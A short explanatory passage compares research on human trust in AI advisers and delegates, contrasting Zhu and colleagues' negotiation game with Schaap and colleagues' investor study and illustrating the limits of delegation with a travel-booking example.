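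Many players who preferred the adviser said it was effective, and some liked keeping control. Schaap and colleagues' investors gave up control more readily, but they knew the returns in advance. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately didn't tell players that the AI was better than people at the game. Players who had never seen the AI perform had good reason to check its offers. Those who trusted AI more at the start used it more.

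The game was also unusually favourable to a delegate, because the value of their chips was all that mattered for each player, so changing a good offer could only hurt them. In contrast, a traveller who changes a booking that an adviser recommends may be avoiding a self-transfer that the adviser's score ignored.
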